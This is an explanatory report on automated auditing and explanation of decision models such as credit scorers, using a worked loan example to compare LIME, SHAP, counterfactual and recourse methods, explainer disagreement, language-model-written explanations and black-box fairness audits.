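# Automated auditing and explanation of decision models by other models

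## Decision models, and the proposal to have other models check them

A decision model is a model whose output decides, or strongly shapes, what happens to a person. Banks use such models to score loan applicants, benefit offices to flag suspected fraud, employers to rank candidates, and online platforms to sort or suspend accounts. Many are too complex for anyone, including their builders, to follow from input to output. For about a decade, researchers have therefore discussed whether a second automated system could examine a decision model and report where it goes wrong, or explain why it produced a particular output.

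Most decision models rest on profiling. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main law on personal data, defines profiling as automated processing of personal data to evaluate a person or predict something about them, such as their health, reliability or economic situation. *Smart Technologies and Our Sense of Self* (Delacroix and Veale, 2019) describes how this usually works. An organisation trains a model on personal data to predict something consequential, such as whether someone will repay a loan, buy a product or commit a crime, then applies the model to a new person's data. The prediction is the profile, and a rule, often a simple threshold, turns it into a decision. Profiling can also happen earlier, when one of the model's inputs is itself inferred, such as an estimated income. Either way, the patterns are learned mostly from other people's data, and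 may not draw on the applicant's own data at all.

### A loan application

Take a small credit model with three inputs: monthly income in thousands of euros, the number of missed payments on record, and "short", which is 1 if the applicant has lived at her address for under a year and 0 if she has lived there longer. The model computes a score:

z = −1 + 1.0 × income − 0.8 × missed payments − 0.5 × missed payments × short

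The score is in log-odds, the logarithm of a probability divided by its complement. A z of 0 means 50%, and a positive z means more than that. The probability in question is that the applicant will repay, and the lender approves if z is at least 0. (A real lender would want much better than even odds; zero keeps the sums easy.)

An applicant with an income of 2.0, one missed payment and a short stay gets z = −1 + 2.0 − 0.8 − 0.5 = −0.3. That corresponds to a probability of about 43%, and the lender refuses her.

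The last term of the formula is what statisticians call an interaction. A short stay at an address lowers the score only by increasing the effect of each missed payment. One missed payment takes 0.8 off the score of a long-settled applicant and 1.3 off the score of a newcomer. Describing the effect of a missed payment therefore requires stating how long the applicant has lived at the address.

The example is small so that readers can check it by hand, but real models have hundreds of inputs. With 300 inputs, 44,850 pairs might interact, not counting groups of three or four. Training also spreads a complex model's interactions over many weights rather than storing each one as a separate term.

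### Auditing, explaining and access

Auditing checks whether the model as a whole behaves as it should. An audit of the lender's model might test whether it refuses too many recent movers who would have repaid. If recent movers in its market are mostly young people or immigrants, the audit might also test whether the address input stands in for age or origin. Delacroix and Veale describe the risk that a system given only innocuous-looking data will infer race, disability or social status and use the inference to help decide the outcome. Explaining is narrower and means showing why the model gave this output for this person. A model that passes an audit may still refuse someone because of a wrong entry in her file, and a correct explanation of one refusal gives a regulator no evidence about the model's other refusals.

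In this report, an auditor is an automated system, separate from the decision model, that examines the model and reports what it does and where it goes wrong. A person who does this work is called a human auditor. An explainer is also an automated system separate from the decision model, and it gives reasons for the model's output.

Access to the model determines what either can find out. With white-box access, the auditor can see the model's internals, such as its weights. In the loan example, that means reading the formula. With black-box access, it can only send inputs and see outputs. An auditor that sees the scores and already knows the form of the formula could still recover all four numbers from four invented applicants (for example, the one with no income and no missed payments would score −1). If the lender's system returned only "approve" or "refuse", the auditor would need many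 more applicants. An auditor cannot count on knowing the form in advance when the model has hundreds of inputs.

Three kinds of user want the results. A regulator wants to know how the whole model behaves and how it treats groups of people. A human reviewer, who checks or overturns automated decisions within the organisation, needs to know whether to trust the output in a particular case. The person affected, such as a rejected loan applicant, wants to know the reason for the decision, whether that reason is mistaken or unlawful, and what she could do about it, though the law may not entitle her to an answer.

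### Three sources of opacity

In 2016 Jenna Burrell, of the School of Information at the University of California, Berkeley, distinguished three reasons why people fail to understand decision models. The first is deliberate secrecy, when a company or a state keeps the code, the training data or the weights to itself. The second is technical illiteracy, since most people lack the specialist skill of reading code and models. The third is the scale and form of the computation. Only this third problem calls for a machine. Burrell described it as a mismatch between optimisation over very many dimensions at once and the demands of "human-scale reasoning". *Data over dialogue* (2025), a paper about AI in medicine, bases its definition of opacity on that passage.

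She separated them because each kind needs its own remedy, and *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) has since applied the same reasoning to AI governance. Disclosure remedies secrecy if a court or a legislature can compel it, but *The Tyranny of Data?* (2016) points out that companies and governments have clear interests in resisting. The same paper suggests addressing illiteracy through education and through independent experts who advise the people affected.

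Neither remedy works for the third kind. Suppose the lender replaces its formula with a model of 300 inputs, publishes every weight and pays for the best statistician in the country. The statistician still cannot trace how the model arrived at one refusal by reading through it. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) argues that people competent to understand a model in principle may be unable to in practice, because it has too many nodes, connections and weights for a person to go through.

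This is why only the third kind raises the question of whether an automated auditor is needed. A human auditor with the files can overcome secrecy, and a human expert can overcome illiteracy. A machine becomes necessary, if it ever does, where an expert with the files still can't understand the model. Automated tools can also help with the other two kinds. *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018) holds that built-in explanation facilities can address illiteracy as much as the mismatch Burrell described. An outsider can also send a secret model thousands of queries without permission. But in those cases the tool only saves money or gets round a refusal, and a person with access could do the same job.

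Using a model that people can read also avoids the third kind altogether. *The Tyranny of Data?* names this as the main approach but says it may reduce accuracy. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) argues that the decision-maker chooses the algorithm and so controls how opaque it is, that the loss in performance from an explainable model is often small, and that useful disclosure is often feasible even for models nobody can fully explain. A principal-agent problem arises when one party acts for another, knows more and has interests of its own. A lender that benefits from being hard to question fits that description, so a regulator should not take its word that the opacity is unavoidable.

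If that is right, the regulator should first ask why the lender needs the complex model, and an automated auditor is second best. The argument seems sound, but a difference that is "often small" may still be large in some cases, and organisations already run complex models that somebody has to check in the meantime.

### AI Guardians

The best-known early version of the proposal comes from Amitai Etzioni, a sociologist at George Washington University, and Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist who then headed the Allen Institute for AI. Their *Keeping AI Legal* (2016) divides AI programs into two classes. Operational programs do work such as driving a car or granting a loan. Oversight programs, which the paper names AI Guardians, review the decisions of the operational programs and keep them within the law. Their shorter companion piece for computer scientists, *Designing AI Systems that Obey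 Our Laws and Values* (2016), gives three reasons why people cannot do this unaided. Operational systems keep learning after launch and may stray from their original guidelines, and no person can monitor the changes, least of all in real time. The systems are also opaque, a point for which the article cites Burrell. Finally, they are autonomous, making numerous choices without human input.

Opacity is the strongest of these reasons for having other models check decision models. Autonomy is a reason for some oversight, but not necessarily by a machine. Continuous learning does favour a machine, since people check slowly, but the loan formula above stays fixed until the lender refits it, and for any model like that the argument applies only at each refit. The Etzionis' account of Burrell's third kind of opacity is a little loose, because they attribute it to machine learning "and/or" the number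 of programmers involved. A program with hundreds of authors is hard to grasp as a whole, but each author can explain a part, whereas nobody wrote the parts of a trained model.

The Etzionis' main illustration is a lawsuit against a bank for refusing a disproportionate number of African American loan applicants. The bank answers that a program has made these decisions for three years, and that the bank had stipulated that the software use neither race nor any surrogate for race, such as the zip code. The plaintiffs produce African American applicants whom the bank refused although their credit scores were at least as high as those of white applicants it approved. The court finds discrimination. Because the law punishes deliberate wrongs more harshly, the court must then determine whether the bank had race put in or the program picked it up from the data as an efficient stand-in for class,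 education and geography. An expert witness would have to tell the court that no human can find out by reading the program, and that the program keeps no record of its steps. The Etzionis conclude that the court therefore needs an AI program to examine the AI program.

The paper underplays two points about this case. First, the plaintiffs proved discrimination without using a guardian or looking inside the model. They compared outcomes for similar people, which is a black-box audit done by hand. Second, examining the model may not settle the remaining question of intent, because weights that track race look the same whether or not someone wanted them to. Evidence of intent is more likely to be in instructions, e-mails and choices of training data, which a human investigator can examine.

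The Etzionis do claim that one type of guardian, the interrogator, could tell deliberate abuse from accident. In their example, a bank's program calls in a cancer patient's loan, and the interrogator works out whether the program used records illegally obtained from a hospital or inferred the illness from purchases of a wig, soap and vitamins. This question is more tractable because it concerns which data the program used. They also describe auditors that check whether financial planning software steers clients to products in which its developers have a stake, monitors installed in self-driving cars, and enforcers that act when someone ignores a warning. None of these existed. The shorter article proposes them as a research agenda, and neither article tests anything.

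*Keeping AI Legal* argues that guardians would need a tiny fraction of the time and money that human overseers need, which is plausible. It also argues that guardians would be less likely to violate privacy or intellectual property, because they have no motives or interests of their own. This is less convincing, because whoever builds and pays for an auditor does have interests. According to the companion article, programmers will introduce some guardians at the request of the owners and users of the systems concerned.

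The two articles differ on how capable a guardian must be. One compares it to a household circuit breaker, which is reliable even though it is far simpler than the wiring and appliances it protects. The other says guardians will have to become smarter as the operational programs improve. Both can be true, for different jobs. A circuit breaker compares one quantity with one limit, and a simple program could do the same for the gap in approval rates between two groups. Finding out why the gap exists is a different task, and the circuit breaker comparison gives no reason to think a simple program could do it.

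The Etzionis also ask who will oversee the programs that check other programs. In *Keeping AI Legal* they admit they have "no new answer" and hope at best for an off-switch that gives people ultimate control over both the checking programs and the programs they check. The companion article adds that those who build and employ the systems are responsible for them, so they should also have final authority over them. But an off-switch is useful only if people know when to press it. If they need an auditor because they cannot follow the decision model, they will mostly learn of its faults from the auditor, and an auditor that misses a fault gives them no reason to press the switch.

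### Counter-profiling

In the Etzionis' scheme, owners, courts and law enforcement authorities run most of the guardians. An older idea gives the tool to the people being profiled. The legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt, in her 2015 book *Smart Technologies and the End(s) of Law*, called it counter-profiling, by which she meant data mining on the behaviour of those who do the profiling, whether humans, computing systems or a mixture. She saw it as something people would do together. Delacroix and Veale compare this to the way the press holds important institutions to account. They also list similar later proposals, including GDPR complaints by non-governmental organisations and pooled requests for personal data, which people use to try to reverse-engineer a scoring system. The refused applicant can learn little from her own refusal, but a few thousand pooled decisions might show that newcomers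 with a missed payment fare worse than settled applicants with the same record.

The term is older than the book. Bert-Jaap Koops of Tilburg University used it in *Counter-profiling by 'weak' parties*, a contribution to a report by FIDIS, a European research network on identity. He gave modest examples, such as shoppers who compare prices automatically and guests whose online reviews amount to a profile of a hotel. He suspected that technology shifts power in both directions, but did not claim that the shifts cancel out. FIDIS's *Bert-Jaap Koops: human decency and counter profiling* replied that spontaneous action by citizens may work only if law and technology supply an infrastructure for it. A later FIDIS report describes the difficulty when organisations disclose nothing. A citizen's tool then has to collect all the data it can and mine them in every way it can, which probably produces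 a vast number of possible profiles, and the applicant would still not know which of them the lender had used.

More fundamentally, Delacroix and Veale doubt that reducing information asymmetries addresses the larger problem. Tools that explain a model simplify one piece of software until a person can understand it, whereas Hildebrandt wanted people to be able to anticipate how the whole system of firms, staff and machines would treat them. The history of these tools also fits poorly with the hopes for counter-profiling. Designers of expert systems in earlier decades built explanation facilities mainly for the staff who used the systems to support decisions, rather than for the people affected by those decisions.

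## Explaining a single decision: surrogates, attributions and counterfactuals

The applicant in the loan example has an income of 2.0, one missed payment and a short stay at her address. Her score is −0.3, and the lender refuses her. Three types of method could explain the refusal. A local surrogate is a simpler model that only has to match the decision model on cases like hers. An attribution divides the gap between her score and a reference score among her inputs. A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to be different in her file for the lender to approve her. In principle, each method needs only black-box access to the decision model.

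### Local surrogates

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. A model too complicated to describe as a whole may still behave almost like a straight line in the neighbourhood of one case, and LIME looks for that line in five steps:

1. Describe the case in parts that a person can recognise, such as the words of a text or the patches of an image, whatever the decision model uses internally.
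2. Make many altered copies of the case by switching some of those parts off at random.
3. Send each copy to the decision model and record the output.
4. Give each copy a weight that shrinks with its distance from the original case.
5. Fit a simple model, usually a linear one with few terms, to the weighted outputs. Its coefficients are the explanation.

In symbols, the explanation of case x is the simple model g that solves

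ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of [ L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g) ]

Here f is the decision model and G is the family of simple models allowed. L measures how unfaithful g is to f near x:

L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))², with πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

The sum runs over the altered copies z, and z′ describes each copy in recognisable parts. D is a distance, and σ sets how quickly the weight falls off with distance. Ω penalises complexity, and in the paper it is infinite for any g with more than K non-zero coefficients, so the user never sees more than K reasons.

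For the applicant, hold income at 2.0 and vary only the other two inputs. That leaves four possible files. Her own gets a weight of 1, a file with one change 0.5, and the file with both changes 0.25. The best-fitting line is

surrogate score = 1.22 − 1.13 × missed payments − 0.33 × short

| Missed payments | Short stay | Weight | Decision model's score | Surrogate's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | −0.30 | −0.24 |
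| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 1.22 |

The surrogate gets all four decisions right and identifies the missed payment as the main reason. It has no term for the interaction between missed payments and a short stay, so it spreads that effect over both inputs in proportions that depend on the weights. With weights of 1, 0.1 and 0.01, the coefficients are −1.25 and −0.45, close to the actual effects of a missed payment (−1.3) and a short stay (−0.5) for this applicant. With equal weights they are −1.05 and −0.25. The importance given to her short stay at her address can therefore nearly double depending on σ, a setting that refusal letters are unlikely to mention.

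The kind of output matters even more. Suppose the lender's system returns only "approve" or "refuse", and it refuses the applicant's file but approves the other three. LIME accepts yes-or-no outputs, and with the original weights it gives the missed payment and the short stay the same coefficient, −0.67. With the scores, the missed payment counted more than three times as much as the short stay. Both results are defensible, since removing either fact would have reversed the decision, but an applicant would see them as different explanations.

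The example fits the surrogate to log-odds to keep the sums simple, whereas Ribeiro and colleagues use probabilities. According to *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), log-odds suit a linear surrogate better because log-odds and the surrogate's output can both take any value, but the coefficients then describe changes less directly related to the final decision.

With hundreds of inputs, the explainer cannot try every combination, so it must draw a random sample. Ribeiro and colleagues consider their method "fairly robust to sampling noise" because distant copies get little weight. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) treats the sampling as a source of uncertainty that users should not overlook. The later paper has the stronger argument, since giving distant copies little weight does not reduce chance variation among the near ones. A careful user would run the explainer several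 times and check whether the main reasons stay the same.

Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that if the decision model is highly nonlinear even close to the case, there may be no faithful linear surrogate. They suggest measuring the surrogate's fit on the altered copies and showing the user the result. The last two columns of the table show this fit for the loan model.

LIME is most useful when it exposes a reason that is clearly absurd to anyone who knows the subject. One of the paper's test models sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" and was right on 94% of posts it had not seen. LIME showed that, for one post, the model relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from the message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. The accuracy figure did not reveal this problem. The exact size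 of the coefficients hardly matters for finding such a flaw, but it matters a good deal to someone who wants to know whether she was refused a loan because of her address or her payment record.

### Shapley attributions and the choice of baseline

An attribution gives each input a number for its contribution to one output, measured against a baseline. The most widely used method is SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. Here the inputs are the players. The attribution for input i is

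φᵢ = Σ over S ⊆ F∖{i} of [ |S|! · (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

F is the set of all inputs. S is any group of them that leaves out i, and v(S) is the expected score when the inputs in S have the applicant's values and the rest come from the baseline. The fraction with the factorials is the weight given to each S. The formula is equivalent to starting from the baseline, switching the inputs to the applicant's values one at a time, crediting each input with the change in expected score it causes, and averaging those credits over every possible order.

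The baseline is a person with an income of 2.5, no missed payments and a long stay, who scores 1.5. The applicant scores −0.3, which leaves a gap of −1.8 to divide among the three features. Lowering the income to 2.0 always reduces the score by 0.5. Adding the missed payment reduces it by 0.8 if the stay is still long and by 1.3 if the stay is already short. Each case occurs in three of the six orders in which the features can be changed, so the average change is −1.05. Shortening the stay has no effect before the missed payment is added and reduces the score by 0.5 afterwards, which averages −0.25.

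Suppose the baseline is instead a person with an income of 1.5, one missed payment and a long stay. This person also scores −0.3, so there is no gap between the scores and the attributions must sum to zero.

| | Baseline: income 2.5, no missed payments, long stay | Baseline: income 1.5, one missed payment, long stay |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline score | 1.5 | −0.3 |
| Income | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Missed payments | −1.05 | 0 |
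| Short stay | −0.25 | −0.5 |
| Applicant's score | −0.3 | −0.3 |

If the lender based its letter on the left-hand column, it would tell the applicant that it refused her mainly for her missed payment and partly for her income. In the right-hand column, her income counts in her favour, the missed payment has no effect, and only her recent move counts against her. Both columns describe the same model and applicant, and the arithmetic in both is correct. The zero for the missed payment is especially easy to misread, because it means only that she and the baseline person have the same payment record. Without the missed payment, her score would be 1.0 and the lender would approve her.

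The lender would also refuse the person in the right-hand baseline, and a comparison with someone refused arguably cannot explain a refusal. That is a good reason to require a baseline the lender would approve, but an approved baseline can give the same result for the missed payment. A person with an income of 2.5, one missed payment and a long stay scores 0.7 and gets the loan. Against that person, the applicant's missed payment again receives 0, while income and the short stay receive −0.5 each.

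In practice the baseline is usually a population, and the attributions are averages over its members. Averaging makes the choice of baseline less visible. If the baseline population were split equally between the two people in the table, income would receive an attribution of 0, although it matters in both comparisons. The lender normally runs the explainer and therefore chooses the population.

Lundberg and Lee prove that Shapley values are the only additive attributions with three properties. The attributions add up to the model's output (local accuracy), an absent input gets zero (missingness), and an input's attribution does not fall if the model changes so that the input contributes at least as much as before in every combination (consistency). LIME can lack local accuracy, as in the example above, where the surrogate gave the applicant −0.24 instead of −0.3. The proof is an advantage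 for SHAP, but Shapley values are unique only once someone has chosen the baseline and the rule for filling in absent inputs.

SHAP in principle needs the score for every subset of inputs, or 2^300 subsets for 300 inputs. Kernel SHAP, Lundberg and Lee's version for black-box access, instead samples subsets and fits a weighted linear model to their scores, much like LIME with different weights. It commonly fills in the missing inputs by assuming they are independent of the ones it keeps. The explanation of a real person's refusal may therefore depend on the decision model's scores for people who could not exist, such as a 19-year-old with thirty years of credit history.

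### Counterfactual explanations

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, name three aims that an explanation should serve for an affected person: understanding the decision, contesting it, and changing the outcome next time. They doubt that local surrogates serve these aims for lay people, partly because the surrogates' estimates of importance can vary widely even when the model has a single input. They propose instead telling the person, for example, that they were refused a loan because their income was £30,000 and would have been offered it with an income of £45,000.

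To find one, the explainer searches for an altered case x′ that is as close as possible to the real case x and yet gives the desired output y′:

argmin over x′, max over λ of [ λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′) ]

The first term penalises missing the target, and the second, d, is the distance from the real case. The explainer solves the problem repeatedly, increasing λ each time, until f(x′) is close enough to y′. Wachter and colleagues used a gradient-based optimiser of the kind used to train neural networks, which needs white-box access. For a small model, an explainer can try altered files instead.

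The refused applicant has three counterfactuals that change one input each:

- With an income of 2.3 her score would be exactly 0, and the lender would approve her.
- With no missed payment it would be 1.0.
- With a year at the address it would be 0.2.

These are only the simplest. Every file that the lender would approve is a counterfactual of some kind, including one with no missed payment and an income of just 1.0. A model with hundreds of inputs has vastly more. The explainer has to prefer some of them, and the distance d expresses the preference. Wachter and colleagues suggest adding up the change in each input, after dividing it by that input's median absolute deviation, which is the typical distance of a person from the median. If that figure for income is 0.5, the rise from 2.0 to 2.3 counts as 0.6. If incomes in the lender's data lie closer together and the figure is 0.2, the same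 rise counts as 1.5. Suppose one missed payment and the short stay count as 1 each. Income is then the closest counterfactual in the first case and the most distant of the three in the second. (The formula also breaks down where more than half the people share a value, as they well might for missed payments. The median absolute deviation is then zero, and somebody has to choose another number.)

Wachter and colleagues show how much the choice of distance matters, using a small neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade average, LSAT entrance exam score and race. They asked what would have to change for each student to get an average prediction. With plain squared distance, the search mostly changed the grade average, because grade averages span a much smaller range than exam scores. One student would have needed a grade average of −1.6 and another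 8.4, both of which are impossible. With their preferred distance, the grade averages stayed the same and the required exam scores were between 32 and 36.

For both Black students in the example, the closest counterfactual also changed their race to white, which is direct evidence that the network's output depended on race. But as the paper points out, a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged is not evidence that race was irrelevant, because it is only one of the many changes that would have altered the output.

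The paper recommends giving people several different counterfactuals, which helps, but someone still has to choose which ones. For the refused applicant, the counterfactual about income gives her a target, and the one about her address means she has to wait. She can't undo the missed payment, but if the record is wrong, the counterfactual about it shows her which entry to check. If the lender gave her only the income figure, it would be telling the truth, but she might never check that entry.

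### When a counterfactual is a feasible course of action

Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, define recourse as a person's ability to change a model's decision by altering inputs that she can actually alter. For each person they specify a set of feasible actions, A(x). Age is immutable. Some inputs can move in only one direction, such as whether someone has a doctorate. Others have limits or must be whole numbers. The explainer then looks for the action a with the lowest cost that flips the decision:

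minimise cost(a; x), subject to f(x + a) = +1 and a ∈ A(x)

For linear models, Ustun and colleagues solve this with integer programming, an exact search over discrete options. If the search finds nothing, no feasible action exists and the person has no recourse. The method of Wachter and colleagues cannot establish this, because it does not distinguish actionable from immutable inputs and its search can fail even when a solution exists. Ustun and colleagues also criticise it for considering only changes observed in the training data. This criticism seems wrong, because the optimisation above can generate any x′.

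Their experiments show how ordinary modelling choices can remove recourse without anyone noticing. In the first, they trained a series of credit models on data about 30,000 people, varying only a penalty that reduces the number of inputs a model uses. The error rate hardly changed. With a small penalty, every refused applicant had some way to gain approval, but fewer did as the penalty grew. Among those who still had recourse, the smallest change that would gain approval rose, for the median person, from 20 percentiles on some input to 39. The obstacle was one immutable input, whether the person had ever defaulted on a loan. If a lender instead used whether the person had defaulted recently, refused applicants could recover with time.

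A second experiment left people under 35 out of the training data, as happens when young adults have too little credit history to qualify for loans. Under the resulting model, the median young adult would have had to move some input by 66 percentiles to be approved, compared with 14 under a model trained on everyone. Both models approved the same share of people, so the difference did not come from a stricter threshold.

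A change is "feasible" here if the constraints allow it, even if it would be bad advice. For a 28-year-old, the paper lists sufficient changes that include raising the number of payments 60 to 89 days late from none to one. This would improve the person's score, but no lender should recommend it. A feasible change may also fail if other inputs change. The applicant in the loan example could wait until she has lived at her address for a year, but if she misses a second payment in the meantime, her score will be −0.6. Ustun and colleagues suggest listing the inputs that must stay the same, or recommending a change large enough to leave some margin. They also define recourse for a fixed model, so the advice may no longer hold if the lender refits its formula during the year.

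The integer programme also covers only linear models. For other models, the paper suggests a local linear approximation, as in LIME. The search may then find an action that works, but a failed search no longer proves that the person has no recourse.

### When explainers disagree

An organisation that runs several explainers on the same decision often gets different answers. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Twenty-two almost always used more than one explainer on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the explainers disagree. All but one thought that the raw numbers from different methods were not comparable, so they looked at which inputs ranked highest, in what order and with what sign. One interviewee had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan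 refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

The researchers turned these criteria into measures. Feature agreement is the share of the top k inputs that two explanations have in common, and sign agreement also requires the signs to match. The two SHAP columns for the refused applicant score low on both, even though they came from the same explainer with different baselines. For k = 2, feature agreement is one half because only income is in the top two of both columns, and sign agreement is zero because income counts against her in one and for her in the other.

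Krishna and colleagues then compared LIME, Kernel SHAP and four methods based on gradients, which measure how fast the output changes as each input changes. For a neural network trained on COMPAS, a criminal-risk dataset with seven inputs, ten of the 15 possible pairs of explainers produced negatively correlated rankings of the inputs for some defendants. Disagreement was stronger on a German credit dataset with 20 inputs and severe for a model that classified news by topic, where most pairs matched on the rank of fewer than one in ten of the top words. It was at least as strong for neural networks as for logistic regression. On images, LIME and Kernel SHAP agreed closely when both used the same image patches, but two gradient methods working pixel by pixel had a rank correlation of 0.001.

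In the last part of the study, about two dozen practitioners looked at pairs of explanations for the COMPAS network and said which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses they either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to decide.

Explanations can disagree without any of them being false. For the refused applicant, the effect of one more or one fewer missed payment at her current address is 1.3, while the Shapley attribution is −1.05 with one baseline and 0 with another. All three figures are correct under the credit formula because they measure different things. Krishna and colleagues suggest that, with complex models, explanations may also disagree because each method approximates the model badly in its own way. A formula makes it possible to check which is happening, but the practitioners in the study were explaining complex models, for which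 nobody has the right answer to compare against.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training the decision model so that explainers agree more often. But agreement is weak evidence of faithfulness, since two explainers can miss the same things, and there is a proof that one important group of explainers does.

### What an attribution cannot establish

People mostly read attributions as showing what would happen if an input changed. If income has a large negative attribution, the applicant will conclude that earning more would help. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; published in PNAS in 2024) proves that for a broad class of models this inference may be no better than a guess.

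The theorem applies to methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the output for the case and the average output for the baseline. It is linear if, for a model without interactions, each input gets the attribution it would get on its own. SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, a popular method that adds up gradients along the path from the baseline to the case.

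Even with a single input, an attribution that satisfies completeness can fail to show whether a small change would help the applicant. Suppose the applicant has an income of 2.0 and the baseline 2.5. In one model, the score rises steadily from −0.3 at 2.0 to 0.2 at 2.5. In another, it first falls from −0.3 to −0.4 at 2.1, then rises to 0.2 at 2.5. Completeness requires the attribution to equal the applicant's score minus the baseline's, which is −0.5 in both models. But a small raise would help the applicant under the first model and hurt her under the second.

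The general result treats the reader of an attribution as someone running a statistical test between two hypotheses, for example that the score rises with income near this case and that it falls. Sensitivity and specificity are the guaranteed rates at which the test is right when one hypothesis or the other is true, taken over the worst model in the class. For any test that uses only the attribution,

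specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin toss achieves the same result. The proof works like the income example. For any behaviour near the case, one can change the model further away to give the attribution any value.

The proof makes two assumptions. The first is that the input can take a range of values around the case and that part of the baseline lies outside the range the question is about. Most baselines easily meet the latter condition. The second is that the class of possible models is rich enough to contain the bent ones. This holds for neural networks of reasonable size but not for linear models. Models made of decision trees do not strictly satisfy it because their outputs move in steps, though steps can produce the same effect in the income example.

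Bilodeau and colleagues give two reasons to think the problem is not limited to worst-case models, which real training may rarely produce. First, for a very simple family of curves with one coefficient drawn at random, they show that the sign of a complete and linear attribution is wrong between a quarter and half of the time. Second, they tested ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, one of them about credit approval. They found the right answers by moving one input up and down and recording the network's output. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were about as accurate as guessing in almost every test, both on whether to raise or lower an input and on whether the model was sensitive to it. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but not reliably, and on images every method was near chance. The tests covered only neural networks, and the tabular ones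 were small, so they do not give an error rate for a lender's model. But given these results, anyone who uses SHAP to advise applicants should have to show that the advice is correct.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that attributing an output to inputs one by one can fail even for very simple functions if a single group of inputs is correlated. Bilodeau and colleagues' result, by contrast, requires complex models. *Sum-of-Parts* proposes attributing the output to groups of inputs instead. A lender using this approach might report one number for "missed payments at a recent address" rather than dividing the effect of that combination between the two inputs.

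Some uses of these methods remain valid despite the theorem. For linear models, all the usual methods recover the right answer, which is a reason to use simple models in the first place. The gradient reliably shows whether the output responds to a sufficiently small change. An attribution also still correctly divides the gap between two scores, if that is what the reader wants to know.

Anyone who can query the model can directly test the effect of changing its inputs. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate how many queries this takes if the output cannot change faster than a known rate. Suppose the question is whether shifting the inputs by up to 5% can move the output by more than 1%. For ten inputs together, about 20,000 queries find the effect over 90% of the time, with no false alarms. For a single input, their formula gives five queries under the same conditions. The number grows exponentially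 with the number of inputs, so the method suits narrow questions like the refused applicant's. To learn whether an income of 2.3 would be enough, the lender can send the model her file with that one change. Any counterfactual explanation can be checked in the same way.

### From numbers to prose

Few applicants could use a table of log-odds, so developers now have language models write explanations from attributions. The explanation then depends on a second model, which makes errors of its own.

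*Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) gave several language models SHAP attributions, had each write short texts about individual people's predictions, and checked whether the texts gave the right value, sign and order of importance for the inputs. The two most expensive models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1, were the most faithful. The two small models got the sign right in only 71% to 76% of cases. Mistral Large was in between, at 81% to 97% depending on the dataset.

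A wrong sign is a serious mistake here because it tells people that something counted against them when it helped. The weaker models tended to replace what the attributions showed with what sounded plausible. In a third of the cases in a dataset about students, all three main inputs pushed towards passing, and two of the models described favourable facts as risks. A language model asked to explain why the applicant was refused could easily make the same mistake and write that her income was too low, although her income has an attribution of +0.5 against the lower-income baseline. The weaker models' errors also fell unevenly across social groups, with 19 such disparities in all. The two best models showed none, mainly because they got the relevant cases right for everyone.

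A stronger language model therefore removes much of the problem, and a checking step may remove more. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026) describes a system in which one component writes the explanation and another checks it. The checker uses a language model to extract each input's rank, sign and value from the text, then compares them with the SHAP table and reports any mismatch. Extraction can also go wrong, but it is easier than writing the explanation.

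Written explanations can also do well on other measures without being more faithful. In *NEURON* (2026), a system for explaining clinical predictions, the written explanations scored 0.81 overall on criteria meant to reflect human needs, against 0.56 for the bare SHAP values. They scored 0.79 against 0.27 on how well they helped people make sense of a prediction. The texts mentioned inputs that accounted for 94% of the total attribution, but a text could score well on this coverage measure even if it got the sign of an input's effect wrong.

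All of these checks compare the prose with the attributions, not with the decision model. When the checker in the agentic system finds no mistakes, it reports that the text is "100% faithful to the SHAP table". It would pass a letter that gives the refused applicant's missed payment as the reason, or one that gives only her recent move, as long as each matched the table for its own baseline. She can't tell that the other letter was possible unless hers states whom the lender compared her with.

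## Auditing a whole model by programmed queries

An auditor with black-box access can find out whether the lender's model turns away too many newcomers, not just why it refused one of them. The auditor sends the model a population of files, records the outputs and tests them for a property specified in advance. An ordinary script can do all of this, but unlike a language model, it tests only what its programmer thought of.

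Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes*, point out that a disparity between groups depends on the population as well as on the model. The auditor's choice of population can therefore determine the result. In the loan formula, a short stay counts only together with missed payments. An auditor that sent the lender only clean payment records would find that newcomers and settled applicants with the same income get the same answer. That finding would be correct for those records but not for the people who actually apply.

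### Different outcomes between groups

Suppose the auditor sends the model the files of 1,000 past applicants, 500 settled and 500 newcomers. The model approves 250 of the settled applicants (50%) and 200 of the newcomers (40%). The difference between the approval rates is ten percentage points, and their ratio is 40/50, or 0.8.

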